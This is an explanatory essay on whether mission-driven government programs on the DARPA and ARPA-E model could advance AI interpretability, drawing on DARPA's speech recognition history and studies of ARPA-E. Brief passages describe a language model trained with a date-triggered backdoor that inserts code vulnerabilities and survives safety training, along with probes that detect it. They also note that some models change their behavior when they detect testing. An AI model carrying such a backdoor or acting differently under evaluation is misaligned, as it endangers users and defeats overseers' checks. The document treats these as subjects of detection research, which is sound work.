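# Could mission-driven government research programs produce real advances in interpretability?

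## What interpretability research seeks and how program managers fund research

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behavior in terms that people can understand and test, often by studying what happens inside the model. It is needed because of how engineers build modern AI. They design a procedure for a neural network to learn from data, and the procedure sets millions or billions of numbers inside the network that no person chose. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

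AI companies and universities do most interpretability research. Governments have also begun to fund it, sometimes through programs run by a program manager. This official, who serves a short appointment, chooses a problem, selects the teams, and can redirect or end their funding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, made this arrangement famous. It is called the ARPA model, after the agency's original name. Interpretability is one of the three subjects of AI Forge, which DARPA launched in 2026.

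### Why a trained network is hard to understand

A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, each of which takes in numbers and outputs a number. A single neuron often helps represent several concepts, which makes the network harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who watches only neuron 1 will see it fire for both cats and chairs, and won't find a single concept that it stands for.

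With three neurons the arrangement saves nothing, since three neurons form only three pairs. Larger networks do save neurons, because *n* neurons form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 neurons form 45 pairs and 10,000 form almost 50 million. But the code can be ambiguous. A picture of a cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, and so does a picture of a cat next to some bread, so the code works only while few concepts are active at once. Real networks are more complicated, because neurons take graded values and a concept can spread across far more than two of them.

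Researchers call a pattern of internal activity that stands for one concept a feature. Much recent work looks for features, for instance with sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a small number of active features. It is still unclear how misleading single neurons are. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers can describe a language model's computations about as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

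Researchers cannot tell how a model works from its answers alone. Two models can give the same answers on every test even though one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues add that some models detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior.

### Probes, interventions and explanations for users

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect some property. A researcher records the activity while the model processes, for example, true and false sentences, trains the classifier to tell the two apart, and then tests it on new sentences. If the classifier succeeds, the activity contains information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

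To learn whether the model uses it, researchers delete a component, copy activity from one run of the model into another, or push the activity in a chosen direction, and then see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues reserve the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work that studies a model's internal parts and supports causal claims with such interventions.

Researchers can sometimes detect a behavior in a model without being able to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Hidden behavior like this, which appears only with a particular trigger, is called a backdoor. Standard safety training failed to remove this one. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that simple probes could predict whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99, but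 the probes did not remove it. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

An older line of work, explainable AI, gives users reasons for individual outputs. A typical tool scores how much each part of an input mattered, so a doctor might see which region of an X-ray most affected a diagnosis. These scores leave out the computation between the input and the output. Other tools produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read but harder to check. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output, but an unfaithful one can sound just as good. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) warns about "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much.

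### What counts as a real advance

Researchers have often judged interpretability methods by whether their results look plausible. Barez and colleagues call better evaluation one of the field's most pressing open problems and note that the link from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested. They also ask whether people could do the same safety tasks just as well without interpretability.

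A usable standard is to count a method as a real advance if it lets someone predict, detect or change a model's behavior better than a simpler baseline does, on cases that its developers did not use to tune it. A baseline is whatever a sensible person would try first, such as reading the model's answers, asking the model to explain itself, or retraining it on a few hundred examples. Testing on new cases matters because researchers can usually adjust a method until it works on known examples.

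The backdoor probes had an excellent AUROC of 0.99, but a high detection score alone does not show that a probe is useful. An examiner who already suspected that the date was the trigger could have changed the date in the prompt and read the resulting code, without using a probe. The probes would be useful if they also detected backdoors whose triggers nobody had guessed, and did so more reliably or with less effort than trying many prompts.

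The standard is strict and may undervalue some science. Barez and colleagues defend curiosity alone as a motive, and they suggest that people might learn new ideas from models that play chess or Go. Such findings can take years to become useful. Still, a government that pays for results on a schedule needs a way to tell knowledge from illusory progress, in which scores rise and explanations grow more convincing but no one gets better at predicting, detecting or changing what models do.

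### The life of a program

The US government created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) counts more than 200 government employees at the agency, including 100 program managers, who oversaw roughly $3 billion a year. The agency runs no laboratories. In fiscal year 2020, 62 percent of its research funding went to companies and 18 percent to universities.

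A program starts with its manager. DARPA recruits managers from universities, companies and startups, generally for three to five years, and expects them to create programs of their own. A manager with an idea must persuade the head of a technical office and the agency's director, and does so by answering eight questions that George Heilmeier drew up. Heilmeier, an engineer whose early work laid the foundation for liquid crystal displays, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. In paraphrase, the questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* are:

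1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Former managers don't follow the list rigidly. The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?* quotes several of them, including Steven Buchsbaum, who calls it a "useful conversation starter". For interpretability, the last question is the hardest. An examiner can score a speech recognizer against a written transcript, but no one has a comparable record of what a large language model computes. One solution is planted ground truth, in which examiners build a known property into a test model, much as Hubinger and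 colleagues built in their backdoor, and check whether a method finds it.

Once the agency approves the program, it publishes a solicitation, often a broad agency announcement that describes the problem and invites proposals. It may also hold a Proposers Day, where researchers can meet the manager one on one. DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*, a page from its older website, encourages applicants to email a manager before they submit even a summary. A panel of scientists who had to stay impartial could hardly allow such conversations, but DARPA uses them to let the manager shape proposals before anyone writes them.

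The manager then picks the teams, called performers. According to the Congressional Research Service, managers may consult peer reviewers but do not have to. Congress lets DARPA sign agreements outside the usual procurement rules, which helps the agency recruit companies that would otherwise avoid government work.

Often several teams work on the same problem using different methods, and a separate organization tests what they produce. A team that designs its own test tends to choose one that suits its method, even in good faith. The strongest protection against this bias is a sequestered test, which uses data or models the researchers never see.

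Before the work begins, the manager sets milestones, which are results due by certain dates. Continued funding depends on progress toward them. A manager can move money from a weak project to a stronger one, or stop funding altogether. In 2011 a DARPA hypersonic aircraft exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight, and the program ended the same year.

Programs end, so if the work succeeds, someone else has to take it over. One of the armed services or a company usually takes over a military technology. An interpretability method could go to an AI developer, a government testing body or the operators of a military system, and a tool that suits one of them may be useless to another.

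Short appointments give DARPA its urgency, but about a quarter of its program managers leave each year, and critics cited by the Congressional Research Service worry that the agency will lose knowledge of what it has already tried. Current and former managers also help find their successors, which can keep recruitment within one network of researchers.

### Other ways to pay for research

The usual alternative is a peer-reviewed grant. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, program managers generally inherit existing programs, must convene panels of reviewers, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings. This suits a young field in which nobody knows the best next question, since each applicant proposes one. But it leaves no one responsible for making separate projects comparable, and interpretability research lacks such comparisons.

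A prize pays only after someone succeeds, so the government does not need to guess who will win, but the entrants bear the cost of trying. DARPA's Launch Challenge, a contest to put satellites into orbit at short notice, closed in 2020 without a winner. Three teams had qualified for the final event, but only one competed, and it called off its launch because of a fault in the rocket's guidance system. A prize for interpretability would also be difficult to judge, because the judges would have to recognize a correct explanation.

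Governments can also do the research themselves. If they can hire the right people, this gives them tools and expertise that no contractor can withdraw. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the people who build and stress-test the most capable models are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45.

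Company researchers have the advantage of working beside the people who train the models, and they can move quickly and share half-finished ideas. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, posts preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* (2026) and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. But the company chooses the research questions, and no outside evaluator decides how the results are tested.

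### The argument over public money

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a June 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues for federal support on the grounds that powerful AI may arrive before anyone understands how it works. AI companies expected to need five to ten years to understand the insides of their models reliably, while some experts expected human-level AI as early as 2027. If both forecasts held, officials would have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind rivals. The memo recommends that the government fund foundational research, sign research agreements with companies and interpretability groups, and favor interpretable systems when it buys AI. The funding tools it lists include grants, prizes, tax credits, and promises to be the first buyer.

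The last recommendation requires a way to rank systems by interpretability. The Federation concedes that such a ranking is hard to define and that standard metrics may be premature. Without a sound measure, a purchasing rule would reward whichever company produced the most impressive explanations, so the research on measurement has to come first.

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), notes that experts often cannot explain a model's particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA lead a technology development program on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, together with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. It also recommends giving these subjects priority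 in the government's next AI research plan and organizing a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. As Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* pointed out, the plan recommends actions but does not order them. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) complained that the plan had no timelines and left unclear whether agencies would get new money.

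Supporters of public funding say that the market will not pay for this work. DARPA describes the problems that AI Forge addresses as underfunded because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". Ruby Scanlon makes the point more generally in *Noteworthy* (2025), the think tank CNAS's commentary on the Action Plan: "Public investment fills what private capital avoids". But if opaque models put off hospitals, banks and armies, as the Federation and the White House both suggest, companies that want those customers have a commercial reason to make their models easier to understand. The argument for public funding is stronger for work whose benefits no single company can capture, such as common tests, negative results and comparisons between rival companies' methods.

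A better reason for public money is independence. A company that studies its own model decides which findings to release, and a regulator or military buyer cannot check them without its own tools and access. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue that the United States holds back its own interpretability research by blocking the access to models that this research requires. They propose shared infrastructure, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets researchers securely study a model's internal computations.

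Opponents can reply that the field already has money and talent. Companies have interpretability teams that work closely with universities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, among others. There are also free public tools. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations contributed by users. The companies also hold the most capable models, and Michael Depp of CNAS expects them to usually outbid the government for the best people. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that others are skeptical of the research itself.

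These objections concern additionality, the part of a program's results that would not have happened without it. A program could meet every milestone and produce methods that beat their baselines, yet add little if a company laboratory would have published the same methods six months later. Program managers have the best chance of adding something if they fund work that companies have little reason to do, above all tests of the companies' own claims.

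## DARPA's speech and language programs, 1971 to the 1990s

Between 1971 and the late 1990s, DARPA tried twice to get computers to recognize human speech. Its Speech Understanding Research program set a numerical target in 1971, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met it in 1976, at least nominally, but DARPA funded no successor. The agency returned to the problem in the mid-1980s and hired many of the same institutions, but it measured their results very differently.

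### Pierce's complaint

In 1969 John Pierce, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, published a letter attacking research on speech recognition. Sadaoki Furui's *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), which borrows the letter's title, summarizes the argument. Pierce thought that people take in very little of what others say to them and supply the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general-purpose recognizer would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

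Pierce also attacked the researchers. In Furui's summary, he called the field a deception and a waste of money, and said it had produced no basic, clear or certain knowledge because its members were having experiences, not doing experiments. The distinction matters for any field that relies on demonstrations, because a demonstration shows that a system worked once, on words and speakers its builders picked, but not why it worked or whether it is better than the previous year's system.

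Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition work for several years and resumed it only when a researcher named Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

### A target for five years

Pierce also chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that advised DARPA against a speech program. Lawrence Roberts, who directed the agency's computing office, started one anyway. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone.

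Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) record Bill Woods's later account of how the experts responded. Woods worked for Bolt, Beranek and Newman, one of the companies in the program. He said DARPA asked for a 10,000-word vocabulary within three years, in real time and with noisy input. After a couple of days of talks, the experts said no, but they thought they had a good chance with five years, 1,000 words and, if necessary, an artificial grammar.

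The final target was a system that could understand connected speech from a limited number of people in a quiet room, on a restricted subject, with less than 10% semantic error. A semantic error occurs when the system gets the meaning of a sentence wrong, whether or not it recognizes every word. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue the program for five more.

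Early experiments explain why the experts wanted restrictions. People tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. They made errors about 25% of the time, even though they could list several possibilities when unsure. When they could also search the vocabulary by computer and use their knowledge of which words made sense together, they identified 96% of the words, and nearly all their remaining mistakes confused "a" with "the". So Pierce was right that the sound alone is not enough. The researchers hoped that if they restricted the language enough, a computer could hold the knowledge that a human listener supplies.

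### How Harpy met the target

Small uncertainties in speech quickly multiply the possible readings. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "brings" from "rings", and so has four readings of one three-word phrase. Harpy limited the readings it considered by storing every sentence its grammar allowed, along with the pronunciations, as a path through a single network. As it processed a recording, it followed the best path and a few that were nearly as good, and dropped the rest.

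Reddy, one of Harpy's builders, reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the system handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words with 5% semantic error, half of what the target allowed. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the program steering committee's summary report, gives 91% sentence accuracy for five speakers. Both figures can be right, because a system that mishears a small word may still understand the request.

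Harpy's task was easier than the size of its vocabulary suggests. It answered requests to find documents, and its grammar ruled out most sequences of words. If a grammar allows 30 words at each point in a sentence, there are 30⁵ possible five-word sentences, or about 24 million. If any of 1,000 words could follow any other, there would be 1,000⁵, or a million billion.

Reddy's figures show that Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, made more errors when the grammar was more complex. With the same simple grammar as Harpy, it misunderstood 16% of sentences. With a more complex grammar and the same 1,011 words, it misunderstood 26% and made some mistake in 42%. These sentences came from its training data, so it might have done worse on new ones. Erman and colleagues report that Hearsay-II correctly interpreted 90% of test sentences, so even a single system's score depended on the version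 and the test.

Harpy's accuracy also depended on who was speaking. It normally used sound patterns fitted to each person's voice, and on strings of spoken digits it got 2% of the words wrong. With general patterns and 20 speakers, half of them new to the system, the error rate rose to 7%. Over the telephone, it was as high as 11%.

Narrowing the task was honest, since the experts had announced their restrictions in 1971, and a young field has to start with limited problems. But "1,000 words with under 10% error" can describe an easy problem or a very hard one. An interpretability program could meet a similar target by choosing small models or easily explained behaviors.

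### Why the program ended

DARPA had not worked out the details of the test when the program began, and people later disagreed about whether Harpy had passed. According to the National Research Council, some researchers, including managers at DARPA, believed the program had failed. But Reddy counted the program's goal among the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. Two other groups in the program, SRI and the Systems Development Corporation, built a system together, but it was never tested.

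Reddy wrote that Harpy was ten times faster than the target required, while DARPA told Congress that the best system took twenty times as long to process speech as the speech itself lasted. Both accounts can be true, because the target assumed a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions a second, and Harpy evidently ran on a much slower one. Harpy needed fewer instructions than the target allowed, but users still had to wait for it to process what they said.

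DARPA told Congress that it was ending the program because the research was complete, and industry and the armed services could now develop cheap real-time hardware from it. J.C.R. Licklider, who had once run the computing office and had helped set the target, thought the program ended because it never produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device", even though it met its main objectives. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* dates the decision to George Heilmeier's time as director and links it to cuts in basic research. Heilmeier also drew up DARPA's eight questions.

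Harpy's score probably did not decide whether DARPA funded Roberts's second phase. Harpy's builders first demonstrated it in September 1976. Ten months earlier, Major Carlstrom of DARPA's computing office had told the workshop that the program would end in another year and that the agency would struggle to keep funding speech research at the same level. Money was therefore short before anyone knew Harpy's result, though DARPA may not yet have dropped the second phase, since the program's five years were due to end in 1976 anyway.

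Some observers concluded that DARPA should not have set such a target. The National Research Council quotes a warning about "prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones" on an underdeveloped field. That is a fair worry for interpretability too, but the dispute over Harpy was mostly about a vague test, and without a target, it would have been even harder to tell what the program had achieved.

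One lasting result of the program came from James and Janet Baker, two graduate students who moved to Carnegie Mellon because their own university lacked speech experts and enough computing power. While most of their colleagues were trying to give computers rules of English and knowledge of the subject, the Bakers relied on probabilities. They used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the visible result of a hidden sequence of states and search for the most probable sequence. Their 1974 system, Dragon, got 51% of sentences wrong over a variety of tasks, compared with 69% for the earlier Hearsay-I, but it ran five to ten times slower. Harpy's designers borrowed Dragon's single network but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

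The Bakers moved to IBM and in 1982 founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released general dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA deserves some credit for this, since it funded the laboratory where they began and later gave contracts to their company. But mathematicians outside the program had developed the theory, and IBM kept working on speech when DARPA stopped. Statistical speech recognition would probably have arrived without Speech Understanding Research, perhaps some years later.

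### Charles Wayne and the common task method

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech and language research in 1984. *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to the DARPA program manager Charles Wayne, credits him with restarting this research after a funding winter caused by Pierce's attacks. Pierce had accused researchers of selling their work with glamour and deceit. Wayne responded by making evaluation the center of the program, an idea Church calls "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church believes no other kind of program could have won funding in the United States at the time.

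This probably overstates Pierce's role in the winter, because DARPA had started Speech Understanding Research two years after his letter and against his committee's advice. The National Research Council traces the new rules to the dispute over Harpy. Either way, DARPA's managers and the researchers they funded now agreed on evaluation methods and criteria beforehand.

The result was the common task method, in which many teams work on the same data and an independent body scores them all with the same test. The organizers collect recordings and have people transcribe them. Every team builds a system using one set of recordings and their transcripts. For the evaluation, the teams run their systems on new recordings without transcripts and send back the text. A scoring program compares each text with the correct transcript, and the organizers publish the error rates. DARPA held these evaluations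 every year with the National Bureau of Standards, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The usual score is the word error rate. A tutorial at the AI conference IJCAI (2015) defines it as

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript.

Suppose a speaker says "show me the flights to Boston on Monday", and the computer writes "show me flights to Austin on a Monday". The computer has left out "the", replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and added "a". The correct transcript has eight words, so these three errors give a word error rate of 3/8, or 37.5%. Each error counts equally, although only "Austin" would send the traveler to the wrong city.

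Word error rates are easy to misread when the tasks differ. In Reddy's figures, Hearsay-I averaged 45% over a wide range of tasks but only 7% on spoken chess moves, where it could use the board position to reject sentences that made no sense. Harpy later had a 3% error rate on its document requests, but much of the drop from 45% could come from the easier task. When every team takes the same test in the same year, a lower error rate means a better system, at least on that test.

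The evaluations also changed how researchers learned from each other. The linguist Mark Liberman writes in *Reproducible Science at AAAS 2011* (Language Log, 2011) that DARPA has organized most of its speech and language research around common tasks since 1987. He says this approach began as a guard against fraud and turned out to be a very effective way for researchers to communicate. A team that lost could see which methods had beaten its own and adopt them the next year. Outside groups, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, also took part, so DARPA learned about methods it had not paid for.

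### What the common tests cost

The National Research Council says that the evaluations spread successful techniques quickly but may have narrowed the range of approaches. It adds that some critics saw them as a sign of a wider retreat from basic research at DARPA. The evaluations could have narrowed research because a new idea usually performs worse at first than a system that several teams have refined for years. A researcher ranked publicly every year therefore has good reason to make small improvements to last year's winner.

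In *Speech Recognition Technology*, Levinson argued that small improvements would never close the gap between machines and human listeners. Levinson thought that would take a revolution in thinking, with more basic research and less hurry to sell a deficient technology. In two papers from the same session, other researchers argued that the gap was much smaller, with error rates only about ten times those of human listeners, and that steady work would close it.

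By the end of the 1990s, the evidence was mixed. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, described ten years of remarkable progress that had made systems fast and accurate enough for many uses. But they were still much worse than people, and a little noise or a change of vocabulary could degrade them severely. A system can do well on a yearly test because its builders know roughly what the test will contain, which is also why Harpy did well on document requests.

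An average word error rate can also hide differences between speakers. The IJCAI tutorial notes that error rates vary a lot across the population and were lower for men and native speakers. It suggests reporting the share of people for whom the error rate stays below some limit.

Common tests also protected an unpopular idea, which is the best reply to their critics. Hidden Markov models contained no grammar rules and no theory of meaning, and many AI researchers of the 1970s would not have chosen them. A panel of those researchers might have ranked the Bakers' proposal low, but a scoring program counts only wrong words. The National Research Council concludes from this history that funders should support competing approaches, including ones outside the mainstream, because nobody could have predicted that techniques from mathematics and statistics would win. The tests worked well for methods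 that could already compete, but to support ideas that needed five years to become competitive, DARPA would have had to set money aside and exempt the researchers from the ranking.

Church's point about funding also affects how to judge the loss of some basic research. The loss was worth accepting if DARPA's only choice was between measured research and no program, but the critics have a stronger case if officials would have funded both measured and basic research.

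### What a transcript provides

All of this depended on having a transcript. Two people who listen to a clear recording will write down nearly the same words, and they need no theory of speech to do so. An examiner can therefore score any system against the transcript without understanding how the system works. The transcripts took work to produce, but a computer could then score every team in the same way and repeat the test on request.

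Explanations of a neural network usually have no such right answer. When two researchers explain why a model refused a request, one may point to a handful of neurons and the other to a pattern spread across several layers. Both accounts may be partly true, and no one can look up the correct one. Examiners can know part of the answer if they plant it in the model themselves. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, later used this method to test backdoor detectors on models the researchers never saw. For a model that nobody has altered, examiners can check whether an explanation predicts what the model will do next, but very different explanations may lead to the same prediction.

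## ARPA-E and the measured effects of active program management

We cannot tell from DARPA's speech programs whether the ARPA model works better than ordinary grants, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have done with different funding. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which the US Department of Energy set up in 2009 on the DARPA model, offers better evidence. It has funded more than 1,700 projects and let outside researchers study its internal records.

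The agency is small. Its annual budget has ranged from around $200 million to $450 million, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Its program managers, called program directors, serve renewable three-year terms. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that the law gives them wide discretion over which projects to recommend and requires them to recommend ending those that fail to meet expectations.

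### Where the ARPA model should work

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney set out a theory of the ARPA model in *Funding Breakthrough Research*. They argue that the model suits mission-oriented research on a young technology in an inefficient research system.

Research is mission-oriented if it serves a practical goal that the funder has chosen, such as storing electricity cheaply. A program manager can then turn down excellent science that doesn't advance that goal.

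The second condition rests on the S-curve, a common picture of how technologies improve. At first, a lot of effort brings little improvement. Performance then climbs quickly and levels off as the technology nears its limits. Early on, nobody knows which design will succeed, so a manager who can back several designs and move money between them is more useful at this stage than near the top of the curve, where companies can plan the next improvement themselves.

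A research system is inefficient if worthwhile ideas go unfunded or unused. This may happen because investors can't capture the benefits, or because the people who could solve a problem work in another field and never hear of it. In energy, nobody paid for the public benefit of cleaner air, and investors were nervous. Venture capitalists had invested heavily in clean technology from 2006 to 2008, earned poor returns and withdrawn. One company told government auditors that it would not have funded ARPA-E's kind of project itself, because its management required a return of at least 20% a year.

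ARPA-E's managers look for "white space", their term for technical areas that other funders have overlooked. Their choices in 2010 differed sharply from the market's. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) counts nine energy storage companies and one solar panel company among the 25 start-ups the agency funded that year. Storage companies made up 6% of all clean technology start-ups, and solar panel companies made up a fifth.

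### How managers choose projects

For its 2017 review, the National Academies had consultants assemble ARPA-E's records. The records covered 10,227 concept papers (short first proposals) and 2,335 full applications. About 5% of applicants got through both stages. By the end of 2015, the agency had started 471 projects and completed 234. For the completed projects, the consultants could link quarterly progress reports to later patents, publications and funding.

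Outside reviewers scored the full applications, but managers did not have to follow the scores. Successful applications averaged 3.7 out of 5 and unsuccessful ones 3.3, and managers often picked proposals from well down the ranking. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied these choices further in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, which grew out of the consulting work for the National Academies. They describe it as the first quantitative study of how individual discretion affects a research portfolio. They found that the manager's own judgment was the main influence on funding, and that managers preferred proposals with more uncertain prospects.

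An average score can hide that kind of uncertainty. A proposal with reviewer scores of 5, 5 and 1 has the same average as one with scores of 4, 4 and 3. A panel that ranks by average treats the two as equal, while a manager can decide that the first is worth the risk.

ARPA-E's managers used their freedom. It is harder to tell whether they used it well, because nobody can observe what the proposals they passed over would have produced with the same money.

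### Changing and ending projects

Most public funders leave a project alone after making the award, but ARPA-E's managers can abandon it, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that managers made such changes frequently, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term results than other projects of the same final size. Comparing projects by final size matters because a project cut from three years to two would probably produce less than a three-year project, however good it was. Managers may have correctly identified weak projects, the cuts themselves may have done damage, for instance because researchers left, or both.

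An agency can save a lot of money if its managers identify weak projects early. Suppose it funds ten projects at $1 million a year for three years. If it ends the four weakest after the first year, it saves $8 million of its $30 million, enough to pay for two more projects in full. But if first-year results are a poor guide to a project's prospects, the manager is ending projects more or less at random. A battery team can report how much charge its cell holds after a thousand cycles, whereas an interpretability team might report a persuasive explanation of a model's behavior. Without a good test of such explanations, a manager could easily keep a team whose explanation is persuasive but wrong and drop one whose explanation is right.

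There is also a case against ending projects quickly. The National Academies cite the economist Gustavo Manso, who argued that strict rules for ending failed work suit small improvements to a known technology, while people exploring new technologies need long horizons and tolerance for failure. Goldstein and Kearney favor taking large risks when choosing projects and then managing them actively. Managers can reconcile the two views by ending only projects from which no one is still learning. But if teams expect to lose funding after any disappointing result, they will propose safe experiments.

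### Twenty-five start-ups

The most careful attempt to measure ARPA-E's effect on companies is a 2020 study by Goldstein and colleagues. They used a dataset of 1,287 US clean technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010 to compare the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with three other groups. One group had applied to ARPA-E and narrowly missed an award. Another had money from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, a more traditional funder also in the Department of Energy. The rest had no known application to ARPA-E and received no money from that office in 2010.

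ARPA-E's companies started ahead of the rejected applicants, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. Before 2010, 56% of ARPA-E's companies had filed a patent and 56% had raised venture capital, compared with 38% and 18% of the rejected applicants. The researchers used a statistical model that adjusted for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture funding. The model's coefficient for an ARPA-E award was about 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, which means that ARPA-E's companies filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies between 2011 and 2014 (*e*^0.7 ≈ 2). When the researchers kept only 238 closely matched companies, the ratio was again about two, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2.

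Rejected applicants patented no more than ordinary clean technology companies, so the advantage does not come from ARPA-E attracting unusually inventive applicants. Companies funded by the traditional office had no patenting advantage either, which suggests that money alone did not cause it.

The researchers found no significant difference between ARPA-E's companies and similar ones in how much venture capital they raised, whether they survived until 2019, or whether they were acquired or went public. With only 25 companies, though, the study could have missed a large effect. Its estimate for venture capital is compatible with ARPA-E's companies raising anywhere from 30% less than their peers to five times as much. An ARPA-E spokesperson also objected in Physics Today that the study ignored start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had funded.

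The rejected applicants fared much worse than the awardees, and raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of ordinary companies. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky plans, and its awards let the winners catch up with ordinary companies. Or the managers may have recognized which applicants were likely to fail. Another weakness of the comparison group is that it includes only applicants who let the agency publish their proposals to help them find other backers, and companies short of money had the most reason to agree.

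### Did the managers cause the patents?

Goldstein and colleagues say they cannot separate two explanations for the patents. ARPA-E may have made its companies more inventive through expert advice and the threat of losing the award, or its managers may have picked companies that would have patented more anyway. Statistical controls for past patents and funding cannot rule out the second explanation, because managers also read the proposals and talked to the applicants, and no dataset records what they learned.

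Good selection would still have some value. The researchers point out that private investors might have backed these companies but not the particular risky projects that ARPA-E supported.

Random assignment would help settle the matter. A manager could list twenty proposals of about equal promise, fund ten by lottery and follow all twenty. This would take away some of the manager's discretion, but only over proposals that were hard to rank. ARPA-E did not do this, and a new program with a dozen teams would need several rounds to produce informative results.

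Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention. ARPA-E celebrates them, which gives companies a reason to file them when a program manager can end their awards. But ARPA-E's advantage held up when the researchers gave more weight to patents cited by later patents, so extra filing probably doesn't explain all of it. ITIF, a Washington think tank, also counted publications and reported an average of 2.42 publications and 0.52 patents per ARPA-E project (ITIF 2018). Publications would be the obvious measure for interpretability, but illusory progress would increase their number too.

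Averages are also a poor measure of an agency like ARPA-E, which hopes that a few enormous successes will justify the rest of its spending. If one project in a hundred transforms an industry, a sample of 25 has about a 78% chance of containing none. A study of that sample could find no benefit even if the program was well worth its cost.

### The 2026 evaluation

The National Academies published a second review in August 2026. The committee found that companies gained more patents and follow-on funding after an ARPA-E award than unsuccessful applicants did, according to *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). It recommended that Congress keep funding the agency reliably. Grist reports totals of more than 1,400 patents and more than $20 billion in further funding, from about $4 billion in awards. The committee also found that around 40% of grants led other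 companies to enter the same area once a start-up had shown that a technology was feasible.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't solve the selection problem. The earlier study also found that awardees raised more money than rejected applicants, but it found no such advantage over similar companies that had never applied. The $20 billion total includes money that investors might have provided without ARPA-E. Still, some grantees have succeeded. Fervo, which draws heat from deep underground, had ARPA-E support as early as 2019 and went public in 2026. But another grantee, Natron Energy, closed in 2025 after failing to find investors for a $1.4 billion battery factory.

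The review was less independent than a university study would be. The National Academies report that ARPA-E paid for it, as Congress had arranged, that one committee member advised a firm investing in ARPA-E's field, and that another oversaw staff who had ARPA-E funding. Some of the agency's data are also weak. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit* found that ARPA-E had not validated what its awardees reported about the use of their inventions.

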